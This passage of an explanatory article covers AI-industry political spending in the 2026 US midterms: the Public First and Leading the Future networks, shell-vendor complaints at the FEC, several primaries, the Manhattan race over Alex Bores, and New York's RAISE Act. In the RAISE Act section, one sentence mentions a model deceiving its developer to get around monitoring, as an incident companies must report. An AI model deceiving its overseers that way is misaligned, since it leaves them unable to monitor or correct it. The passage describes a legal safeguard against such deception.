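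Sledge's article for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), is therefore right that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, even though Public First Action funds super PACs. Both can be true if the money Public First Action gave to super PACs came from other donors. That money came to at least $5.5 million when Transformer calculated it in April, and had reached $24.3 million by the autumn, according to the filings Koltai examined.

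The restriction still allows many uses of Anthropic's money. Public First Action ran an advertisement that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him and urge him to support AI safeguards. It is unknown whether Anthropic's money paid for this ad. Transformer notes that such an ad may not count as political activity under the tax rules, because it does not directly tell anyone how to vote. NOTUS explains that such an ad also stays out of FEC spending reports if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat".

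The gifts may also increase how much the nonprofit can spend on campaigns. Under the usual interpretation of the rules, a 501(c)(4) group must keep campaigning below half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay within the limit.

By 22 June, Public First's network had spent $16.6 million on congressional races, about 70% of Leading the Future's total. If everyone kept to the terms, none of that was Anthropic's corporate money. Transformer was wrong to suspect in April, when the group's super PACs had spent only $3.48 million, that the restriction made Public First a "paper tiger". But it was probably right that the confusion helped the group, because for two months politicians and potential donors believed that one of the world's richest AI companies was paying for its campaigns.

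Amodei separately gave personal money to a super PAC, with no announced restriction. Anthropic's position is much like OpenAI's in that the company says it doesn't fund campaigns, while one of its leaders does so privately. But the Brockmans gave 25 times as much as Amodei, and Anthropic also gave $40 million to the nonprofit that founded the campaign groups.

### Following a dollar

Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include Marc Andreessen, mainly passes money on to other groups and had run no election ads of its own by June 2026. It sent each of its two arms $5 million in December 2025, $5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $10 million in the second, for a total of $20 million each. It also sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee for that state's races.

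FEC reports cover all of these federal transfers, so readers can trace the money from Andreessen to American Mission. In a report dated 10 June, American Mission (2026) listed a payment of $101,980.44 for text messages and media placement, and another of $118,636.11 for producing and placing advertisements. Both were for the campaign of Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican, and both went to Summit Ridge Media Group, at a private mailbox in Reno, Nevada. The report shows how much American Mission spent on Hern that week, but not who wrote the text messages or made the ads.

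Money given to the nonprofit Build American AI soon becomes hard to trace. Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to FEC data in Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. NOTUS reported $5 million, but that cannot be right, because Leading the Future paid out $11 million in 2025 and $10 million of it went to the two arms, leaving only $1 million for everything else. The $500,000 would not cover a $10 million advertising campaign, so Build American AI must have other donors or have received more later.

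Most of the money in the Public First network is hard to trace because it reaches the super PACs through a nonprofit, Public First Action. According to Koltai, the nonprofit gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to Public First PAC. The super PACs' reports list the nonprofit as the donor for each transfer.

Amodei's $1 million donation went to Public First PAC, which raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter and passed $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Jobs and Democracy PAC was spending heavily on Alex Bores's campaign in New York at the time, so some of Amodei's money very likely helped fund that spending. The donation appeared in the second-quarter reports in July, after New Yorkers had voted.

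Transformer points out that Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue but hides most of its own donors. Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, told Transformer that using a nonprofit for this "seems pretty standard", which is true of American politics generally, but the secrecy is still a weakness in a group that asks other organisations to be open. Leading the Future's super PACs deserve credit for naming all their donors, though they do not reveal whom they pay.

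### The Delaware companies

By late April 2026, Think Big had paid $6.5 million, or 96.8% of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid about $4.1 million, or 94.4%, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Lantern and Summit Ridge were both registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025. Both use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and neither has a website. The Campaign Legal Center found no clients for either company outside Leading the Future's committees.

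Its complaint, filed with the FEC on 5 May, accuses the two super PACs of using these companies to hide which businesses did the work. The complaint concerned a little over $10.5 million, but the payments continued. By October, Think Big had paid Lantern $21.3 million and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $17.4 million, or $38.7 million in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis.

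Federal law requires a political committee to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but the committee does not always have to name its vendors' subcontractors. The FEC made this exception in 1983 for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, which had hired a media company. Three facts about the company persuaded the commission:

- It was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it.
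- It had negotiated its contract at arm's length, as independent businesses do.
- It did not have to work full time for Mondale, and it expected to have other clients.

The Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge do not fit this description. Both companies appeared within weeks of the super PACs' first advertisements and seem to have no other clients. Think Big reported paying Lantern for polling, research, television ads, direct mail, text messages, several kinds of consulting and payment processing fees. Established firms rarely offer all of those services, and a company a few weeks old is very unlikely to.

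The FEC has punished this kind of concealment before. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, used his campaign's media firm to pay a telephone company linked to the white supremacist David Duke, so that the company's name would not appear in his reports. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used one of its vendors to pay an Iowa state senator for his support. The commission reached settlements in both cases.

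The evidence against Leading the Future's arms is weaker than it was in the Jenkins and Bachmann cases, where investigators knew who had ultimately received the money and Jenkins admitted the reason for hiding it. The Campaign Legal Center has not identified any hidden vendors and does not know who owns or runs the two companies. It infers the arrangement from dates, addresses and percentages. The inference is reasonable, but only an investigation could settle the question. In its complaint, the center asks for an investigation, civil penalties and an injunction against any violations.

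Leading the Future defended its methods as legal in a statement to Wired, according to The Intercept. It did not answer The Intercept's own request for comment. The defence has some support within the FEC. In 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against a political committee called MAGA PAC. They argued that a committee has to name a subcontractor only when the company between them merely passes the money along. On that reading, Think Big could keep its vendors' names out of its reports if Lantern did some real work itself. The Campaign Legal Center considers this view legally wrong and has challenged the dismissal in court.

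In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, the Campaign Legal Center suggests that some vendors may themselves want to stay anonymous for fear of public criticism for working with opponents of AI regulation. Others may worry about losing political clients, because consultants usually work for one party and Leading the Future works with both.

Secrecy about vendors also makes the ban on coordination hard to enforce. A consultant who works for both a super PAC and a candidate could easily pass plans from one to the other. Reporters and rival campaigns can normally look for shared consultants by comparing their spending reports, but not when almost every payment goes to the same unknown company. The complaint doesn't accuse anyone of coordination.

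The method is also used outside the AI industry. The Campaign Legal Center filed similar complaints against Lead Left PAC, which ran ads in Democratic primaries, and against the campaign of Brandon Herrera, a congressional candidate in Texas.

The FEC could not act on the complaint before the election. It lost its quorum in April 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and President Trump fired a Democratic one (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). Another Republican left later that year, leaving only two of six seats filled, both by Democrats. The remaining staff kept publishing campaign finance reports, which is why so much about the two networks is public. But more than 300 enforcement cases piled up, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for civil penalties.

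The Senate was expected to confirm two Republican commissioners on 7 December 2026. That would restore the quorum and leave two members from each party. Enforcement needs four votes, so either party could block a case. There is still time to act on the complaint against Leading the Future's arms, because their payments to the two companies began in December 2025 and the five-year limit on the earliest of them runs until the end of 2030.

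### The smaller groups

Meta, the owner of Facebook, put its money into state elections. It gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. With Google, it created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for candidates to the state's legislature. Meta's $65 million is close to the $76 million that named donors gave to Leading the Future's super PACs. The two efforts complement each other, whether or not by design, because Leading the Future wants Congress to override state AI laws and Meta is trying to elect state politicians who would write lighter ones.

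Innovation Council Action supports President Trump's AI policy. Taylor Budowich, Trump's former deputy chief of staff, leads it, and the White House adviser David Sacks backs it. The group planned to spend $100 million and to score members of Congress on their support for the president's AI agenda before deciding whom to help or oppose. As a 501(c)(4) group, it faces the same limit on campaigning as Public First Action, so most of the $100 million could not go to elections.

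On the other side, Chris Larsen, a billionaire co-founder of Ripple, funded You Can Push Back and joined the fight over Alex Bores's candidacy in the spring of 2026. Ripple had been one of Fairshake's largest donors, so the people and companies behind the crypto industry's 2024 spending did not all back the same side on AI in 2026.

Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. The new group's supporters include union members, AI safety researchers, current and former OpenAI employees, and John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. It also campaigns for workers' rights, unlike Public First, which works with both parties and concentrates on AI safeguards. Guardrails Alliance had nearly $400,000 in cash at the end of June, when Leading the Future had $31.5 million.

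## March to May 2026: the first primaries, and advertisements that did not mention AI

Leading the Future ran its first ads about candidates in December 2025, one supporting a Texan and the other opposing a New Yorker, according to a CNN report carried by KION, a California television station. Texas and North Carolina held the first primaries on 3 March 2026. Illinois voted two weeks later, and Georgia, Montana and Iowa later in the spring.

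Sledge calculated from FEC records that the two networks spent $50.7 million over the whole primary season, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores in Manhattan. CNBC counted 40 House and Senate candidates on whom the networks had spent money by the end of June, so they spent an average of roughly $750,000 on each of the other 39 or so.

Fairshake had become known for attacking Katie Porter, but the AI networks attacked almost nobody outside Manhattan. By July, Leading the Future had spent $16.5 million supporting candidates and $8 million opposing Democrats, according to Citation Needed. Wieder (2026) reported in the Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* that the network had already spent more than $7.5 million in Bores's race by June, so nearly all of the $8 million must have gone toward opposing him. Public First had spent about $20 million supporting candidates and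 only $98,000 opposing them, all of it against Republicans.

### Texas

Texas had many seats without an incumbent because several members were retiring and Republicans had redrawn the districts in 2025. The Texas Tribune reported that at least seven congressional candidates there got a total of more than $2.8 million from the two networks.

The largest sum, about $747,000, went to Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer from Austin who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC. Gober won the nomination for the 10th district, where Michael McCaul was retiring. This is one of the races where the money is most likely to have affected the result, because American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Gober.

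Jessica Steinmann's win in the 8th district is harder to credit to the ads. American Mission spent about $511,000 on Steinmann, a former Justice Department official, but President Trump had also endorsed her, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The group spent almost $130,000 on Jace Yarbrough, who won the nomination in the new 32nd district when the runner-up withdrew from the runoff.

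The clearest case of backing a candidate who was already ahead was in Lubbock. American Mission stayed out of the first round, where the businessman Tom Sell won 40% of the vote, more than double any rival's share. It then spent about $579,000 supporting him in the first weeks of the runoff.

Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told NBC News (*Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, 2026) that the group chose candidates by sending them a questionnaire and reviewing their public statements and records. The group could have learned a good deal about the Texas candidates' views from their websites alone. The AI section of Steinmann's called for cutting regulations to stay ahead of China, and Yarbrough's listed beating China on AI as a priority. "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits," Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin,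 told the Tribune.

Public First did less well in Texas. Its Republican arm, Defending Our Values PAC, spent almost $480,000 on Carlos De La Cruz, an Air Force veteran, and about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, an Army veteran. NBC News had described both as heavy favourites, but neither won a majority in March, and both went to runoffs on 26 May. Colin Allred, a former Democratic congressman trying to unseat Julie Johnson in the Dallas area, also faced a runoff that day, backed by close to $150,000 from Jobs and Democracy PAC.

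Allred's positions fitted Public First's aims well. He wanted a federal AI framework that left state rules in force, and strategic export controls on chips. His campaign site also had a chatbot, presented as his puppy, that ran on Anthropic's model Claude. Johnson, who had herself called on Congress to regulate AI, said the chatbot was spreading misinformation about Allred's record.

Mealer is a stranger choice. She told the Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and would help write President Trump's AI framework into law. That framework calls for Congress to override state AI laws that it considers unduly burdensome, which is close to what Leading the Future wants. Mealer says it would also provide some safeguards, and Public First accepts preemption if the federal standard is strong enough. Even so, a voter who knew who was paying for Mealer's ads could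 easily have misjudged her position.

Leading the Future made similar choices among Democrats. *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Think Big endorsed Yvette Clarke of New York, who has proposed new rules for AI systems used in housing, employment and credit. It also endorsed Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, whom Public First Action praised in an ad. Both networks presumably wanted good relations with members who would probably be in Congress anyway.

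### North Carolina

In the 1st district, American Mission spent about $500,000 on Laurie Buckhout, who won a crowded Republican primary. Redistricting had made the district more favourable to Trump. Axios counted it as a safe Republican seat, while NBC News still called it a swing district.

The closest of the March races was in the 4th district, around Durham, where the Democratic incumbent Valerie Foushee faced Nida Allam, a county commissioner running to her left. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1.6 million supporting Foushee, most of it in the last weeks. That was about $13 for every vote cast in the race. Foushee's own campaign had reported raising a little more than $550,000, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. With all precincts reporting, Foushee had 61,537 votes and Allam 60,335, a lead of 1,202, according to The 9th Street Journal's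 *Allam concedes to Foushee after close race* (2026).

Public First had a plausible reason to want Foushee re-elected, since she had served on the House's bipartisan task force on AI. But Allam was hardly the industry's candidate, because she wanted a moratorium on data centres. The main AI issue in the district was a proposed data centre. Foushee said she personally did not support the project but trusted local officials to decide.

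In an ad reported by The Intercept (2026), Allam told voters that AI-backed super PACs were paying for nearly $2 million of advertising for Foushee. She linked the super PACs to "the same AI corporation who powered Trump's attacks on Iran"; the US military had reportedly used Claude in its strikes. When Allam conceded, she said, "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress."

Foushee won by 1,202 votes, a margin small enough for the $1.6 million in AI money to have decided the race. But four progressive groups spent nearly $2 million on Allam, according to Fox News' *Nida Allam launches Democratic primary challenge against Rep. Valerie Foushee*. Foushee also had the endorsements of the governor and a former governor. When the two met in 2022, Foushee won by far more, with almost $2.5 million of help from AIPAC. The 2026 result alone doesn't show whether the AI money saved her or gave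 a strong challenger a good line of attack.

Voters would probably also have misunderstood "the AI lobby", because the group that spent the money wants stricter AI rules. Anthropic later said its gift could not pay for such ads.

### Illinois

Leading the Future had its first clear defeat in Chicago on 17 March. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, had backed two former members of Congress running for open, heavily Democratic seats.

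The network spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. in the 2nd district, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. Jackson had a famous name but had also spent more than a year in prison for using campaign money on personal purchases. In January he published an opinion piece on the benefits of AI, and the network committed its money over the following weeks, according to Heartland Signal's *Donna Miller projected to win Illinois 2nd District seat* (2026). Common Dreams, a progressive news site, adds that he wanted his district, one of the state's poorer ones, to get into the AI economy early.

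Jackson lost to Donna Miller, a county commissioner, 40% to 29%, according to Inside Elections' *Illinois Primary Results*. The group Affordable Chicago Now had spent more than $4 million promoting Miller, according to Capitol Fax's *Catching up with the congressionals* (2026). ABC17 News links her super PAC support to AIPAC.

Fortune (2026) reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $1 million on negative ads against Jackson, which would have made this race a direct fight between the two AI networks. The report is probably mistaken. Citation Needed's figures show no Public First spending against any Democrat, and Wieder describes Manhattan as the one big exception to the networks' habit of avoiding each other.

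In the 8th district, Think Big spent $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, who beat Junaid Ahmed, a technology entrepreneur backed by Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Elect Chicago Women, a group with reported ties to AIPAC, also spent $4 million supporting Bean, and Fairshake's Democratic arm spent $557,000, according to ArcaMax. Think Big's spending was about a fifth of the three groups' total.

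Think Big's candidate won the race in which pro-Israel groups spent on the same side and lost the race in which they spent on the opposing side. Two races prove very little, but as with the defeats of Bowman and Bush in 2024, it is hard to separate the effects of different groups' spending. Fairshake claimed partial credit for those defeats, although AIPAC's super PAC had spent far more.

| Race | Candidate and network | Spending | Position beforehand | Result in March |
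|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 10th (Republican) | Gober, Leading the Future | $747,000 | Open seat | Won |
| Texas 8th (Republican) | Steinmann, Leading the Future | $511,000 | Open seat, Trump's endorsement | Won |
| Texas 32nd (Republican) | Yarbrough, Leading the Future | $130,000 | New district | Won after a rival withdrew |
| North Carolina 1st (Republican) | Buckhout, Leading the Future | $500,000 | Crowded field | Won |
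| Illinois 8th (Democratic) | Bean, Leading the Future | $1.1 million | Former member, open seat | Won |
| Illinois 2nd (Democratic) | Jackson, Leading the Future | $1.4 million | Former member, open seat | Lost, 29% to 40% |
| North Carolina 4th (Democratic) | Foushee, Public First | $1.6 million | Incumbent | Won by 1,202 votes |
| Texas 35th (Republican) | De La Cruz, Public First | $480,000 | Heavy favourite | Runoff |
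| Texas 9th (Republican) | Mealer, Public First | $234,000 | Heavy favourite | Runoff |
| Dallas area (Democratic) | Allred, Public First | $150,000 | Former member against an incumbent | Runoff |

### Later in the spring

In April, Leading the Future promised $1.5 million for three more Republicans: Jim Kingston in Georgia's 1st district, Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st and Chris McGowan in Iowa's 4th. All three faced primary opponents in reliably Republican districts. Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan and had not yet chosen anyone in Georgia, according to Fox News. Zac Moffatt, who co-leads the network, described its choices as "pro-innovation candidates" who saw why AI needed national rules.

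A victory like Flint's is weak evidence about the effect of money. The network spent $877,000 on ads for him, and he beat Al Olszewski by 30 points. Olszewski told Wieder that a grassroots candidate had no chance against so much money. He may be right that he could not compete, but Flint had Trump's endorsement and would very likely have won the Republican primary without the ads.

One possible reason to spend $877,000 on a candidate who is likely to win is that a new member will remember who helped. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Tribune that candidates typically notice who is spending on their behalf. American Mission also backed politicians whom voters already knew. According to Common Dreams, it supported Senator Lindsey Graham in South Carolina and Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman running for the Senate.

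In Utah, Public First spent more than $950,000 supporting Celeste Maloy, a sitting Republican congresswoman running in a new district, ahead of her primary on 23 June. The group called her "someone who's worked the issue" of AI regulation. Her opponent, Phil Lyman, took much the same position as she did on the state's most controversial data centre, and both wanted more openness about such projects. Lyman suspected that the spending had to do with Chris Stewart, who co-founded Public First and held Maloy's seat in Congress before her. "It makes you wonder if he's still really controlling that seat," Lyman said. He offered no evidence of that, but voters could reasonably want to know about Stewart's connection to her, and they would not learn of it from an ad by a group with a name like Defending Our Values PAC.

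### What the ads were about

Very few ads in these races mentioned AI. Koltai studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against midterm candidates and found that the networks' ads often left the subject out. The examples in her article come from Google's public archive of political advertising and cover January to late October 2026.

Leading the Future funded two of the advertisements, which had nearly opposite messages. In Texas, American Mission called Gober a "MAGA warrior", after Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". In Utah, Think Big told voters that they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he had "fought back against MAGA".

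Public First's arms did the same. In Texas, Defending Our Values PAC ran ads for De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy PAC ran ads for Allred, and Koltai found that their ads sounded supportive or critical of Trump depending on the audience. The network's ad for Maloy quoted Trump's praise of her. Its ad for Foushee presented her as a progressive who would hold Trump accountable and oppose immigration raids, but did not mention the data centre she and her opponent were arguing about.

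Some of the ads hinted at AI. One for Gober mentioned investing in technology in Texas to "defeat China", and one for Steinmann said she would "promote and advance American innovation". Think Big's ads for Bean and Jackson cited their votes in Congress for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The main exception was Manhattan, where both sides talked about AI because Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act.

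### The argument over leaving AI out

Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, defended the practice to NBC News by saying AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind". He said people were worried about the cost of living, corruption and whether the economy worked for them, and called those concerns "inseparable from AI". Hunt, speaking for Leading the Future, said the debate over AI was "still in its infancy" and that the public conversation would mature as people learned more.

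The AI groups also have precedent for running ads about other issues. Crypto groups have done it, and groups that care about Israel or the environment have long done so. An ad about health care can be accurate and also help elect a candidate who agrees with the group about something else. The candidates don't necessarily hide their views, either. Several of the Texans listed their AI positions on their websites, where voters who looked could have found them.

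Critics object that voters cannot tell what the money is for. The Texas Tribune wrote that the groups had "shrouded their connections to the industry" behind generic names and ads on other subjects. Tiffany Muller, who runs End Citizens United, a group that campaigns against big money in politics, told the paper that AI super PACs do not appear in a race by accident and "are expecting a return on that investment". The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, collected the ads in a public library, *Elections 2026* (2026), to make the connection visible. By early June the library covered ten political groups.

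The critics are right that a typical voter would learn little from the ads about who funded them or why. The ad for Steinmann was about law enforcement and affordability, and the notice at the end named American Mission. A viewer would have had to do some research to find out that the founders of a venture capital firm and OpenAI's president had paid for it, and that they wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

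Carson's defence also fits the Durham race badly. A data centre was already a campaign issue there, and the group still left AI out of its ad for Foushee. Her cautious position on the project might not have won her many votes, which seems a better explanation for the omission than a lack of public interest. Nationally, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million from January to early September on ads that did mention data centres, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), so they evidently thought that voters cared.

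Leading the Future had more reason than Public First to avoid mentioning AI, since polls showed that most voters were sceptical of it and did not want data centres near them. Public First was asking for safeguards, which should have been easier to advertise, but it mostly chose not to advertise them. This suggests that both groups were doing what campaign consultants usually recommend.

### What people concluded from the early wins

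Early reactions were enthusiastic. On 4 March Axios reported that "OpenAI money has entered the chat" and that three "pro-OpenAI lawmakers" were all but certain to reach Congress. OpenAI says it has given nothing to the network. Hunt said the three winners would be "champions for innovation". By 9 April Shaw had written that the industry groups had won nearly every race they spent money on, and Moffatt had told Fox News that the network's "recent success" had allowed it to expand.

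Roll Call (2026) and Weigel's *Big-spending Democratic PACs see mixed results in Illinois* (2026) both described a mixed night in Illinois for the AI and crypto groups. Public First did not look dominant either, with three runoffs in Texas and a near miss in Durham.

The win rate was also partly a result of backing favourites, as Fairshake's had been. Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, nonetheless told the Tribune that the money would "absolutely" influence what Congress decides about AI. Roberts was more cautious, because new members may have little influence and super PACs do not control committee assignments.

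The Durham primary could show how voters felt about AI only among those who had heard about the data centre or seen Allam's ads, because the $1.6 million campaign for Foushee never mentioned AI. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called the race a litmus test of how voters feel about AI, according to NOTUS. By July Axios judged that candidates were "not definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone so far", which fits the spring results better.

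Opponents of at least one early winner, Buckhout in North Carolina, ran an ad before the November election attacking her for having an AI super PAC's support, according to Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026).

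## June 2026: the fight over Alex Bores in Manhattan

Alex Bores, a former computer engineer who represents part of Manhattan's East Side in the New York State Assembly, entered the race for Congress in October 2025 to succeed Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat who had held the seat since the 1990s. The 12th district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person in the country. It has more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*), so the winner of the Democratic primary would almost certainly win the seat.

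Eight candidates reached the ballot. The best known was Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, was famous for attacking President Trump. Micah Lasher represents the Upper West Side in the Assembly and had worked for Nadler, former mayor Michael Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul. Bores was less famous than Schlossberg and had fewer powerful allies than Lasher, but he raised $1.2 million on his first day and had sponsored one of the country's first laws on advanced AI.

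### What the RAISE Act requires

Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Hochul signed it on 19 December on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

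The version that the legislature passed in June was much stricter than the final one. According to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the June version covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. They would have had to publish a safety protocol and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The June version also protected employees who reported dangers and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

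Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed replacing it with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, the California law that Governor Newsom had signed in September. In their press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors complained that large technology companies had spent millions of dollars on lobbying.

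The sponsors won back some of what they had lost. The final act kept the legislature's 72-hour deadline for companies to report a serious safety incident, although Hochul had wanted California's 15 days. The sponsors also got a new state office to oversee AI developers, according to *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) in City & State, a magazine on New York politics.

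The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

- publish a framework that describes in detail how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
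- publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models;
- report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in immediate danger.

Companies must report certain incidents, including any in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

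Lawmakers gave up the outside audits, the whistleblower protections and the ban on releasing dangerous models. The ban was probably the biggest loss, because the final act mainly requires a company to write, publish and follow its own rules. The switch from computing costs to revenue also means that most of the duties don't apply to some well-funded young companies that have little income yet.

Gounardes nevertheless called New York's final act "the strongest law in the country", which is only partly right. The act is stricter than California's law on reporting deadlines and repeat offences, and it lets the new office write further rules, but unlike California's, it does not protect whistleblowers at AI developers.

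### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future accused Bores of "pushing legislation that would hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats" to please his "doomer supporters" instead of seeking national solutions. The network said it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, according to the Associated Press report *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

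This does not fully explain the choice. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06453* records, but the network did not target him. Bores had written the law, resisted the industry's efforts to weaken it and promised to pursue similar rules in Congress. Adam Kovacevich, the head of the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the network's message to politicians was that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target.

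Leading the Future also said that it supported the final version of the act, yet it spent most of its money against Bores, the act's sponsor, after Hochul had signed that version. It objected to what Bores had originally wanted and might try again in Congress.

In Wired in November 2025, before the first ads ran, Bores thanked the group for "raising up the issue" of how to regulate AI.

### The Palantir ads

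Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent nearly $120,000 on a first attack ad in December. An early ad against Bores warned of a "patchwork" of state AI laws. In late January the group spent another $326,000 on an ad about immigration, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

The new ad was about Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Think Big claimed that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE" and powering its deportations. The column *A Congressional Candidate Feared by the Tech Oligarchs* (2026) describes the ad's anxious electronic music, images of paramilitaries and the line "ICE is powered by Bores's tech". Federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, and most of the Democrats in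 the race wanted to abolish ICE.

Part of this is true. Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014, and by the time he left in March 2019 he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. Palantir had a contract with ICE throughout. But according to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026), Bores has said that he never worked on that contract and that his projects were for agencies such as the Justice Department and Veterans Affairs. His campaign says he refused a request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract. It also says that a database system he helped patent in 2018 was for reading bank loan records and had nothing to do with ICE.

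No public evidence contradicts Bores, although most of the evidence in his favour comes from him and his staff. Fast Company interviewed five current and former Palantir employees for *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*. They called the campaign against him opportunistic, and some thought the ads misrepresented his record.

Bores's account of why he left Palantir is somewhat oversimplified. He said in 2022 that he quit "when they made the decision to renew" the ICE contract without the safeguards he had recommended. ICE renewed the contract in August 2019, five months after he left, though his spokeswoman says he had expected the renewal. Critics had publicly objected to the contract for two years before he left, and he secured another job before quitting. A voter could reasonably hold his years at Palantir against him, but the ad's claim that he built technology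 for ICE goes well beyond the record.

Bores's lawyers demanded in a letter that Think Big stop making "false and defamatory statements", but the group kept running the ad. Vlasto called on Bores to disclose everything he had done for Palantir, including his pay. Bores's supporters pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir who supports Trump, was one of the network's donors. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican arm, which was not involved in the race. That is correct, but the same super PAC funds both arms.

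### The money, month by month

Think Big had spent more than $1 million against Bores by 13 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026), and more than $2.4 million by 9 April, according to Shaw. It then spent more than $5 million in the ten weeks before the vote.

Public First entered the race later and spent more. Of the $3.48 million in Public First spending that Transformer had counted by April, about $2.5 million had gone to candidates in Texas and North Carolina, which left at most about $1 million for Bores. By 17 June, groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent over $10 million on him, and the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen had promised another $3.5 million. Brown and colleagues describe Larsen as an investor in Anthropic.

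| Date | Spent against Bores so far | Spent for Bores so far |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | About $120,000 | No AI money reported |
| Late January 2026 | About $446,000 | No AI money reported |
| Mid-February | Over $1 million | Little, if any |
| April | Over $2.4 million | At most about $1 million from Public First |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | Over $10 million, plus Larsen's pledge |
| 23 June | About $8 million | $18 million to $19 million |

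The election-day figure of $18 million comes from Politico, as reported in City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Rogelberg puts the figure at $19 million. Bores said on election night that his opponents had spent "over $10 million", which is more than any published count of their spending.

News reports gave very different totals for the race because they counted different groups on different dates. NPR's early count for groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic was "more than $15 million." The updated version on WYSU gives more than $23 million for the same groups, though a photo caption still has the earlier figure. Sledge, using FEC records in October, put the two main networks at $21.3 million. This count is later than NPR's updated one but lower, so timing cannot explain the gap. NPR may have included committees that Sledge left out.

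If about $8 million of the $21.3 million was spent opposing Bores, Public First spent about $13 million supporting him. That was most of what the network had spent on congressional races by then.

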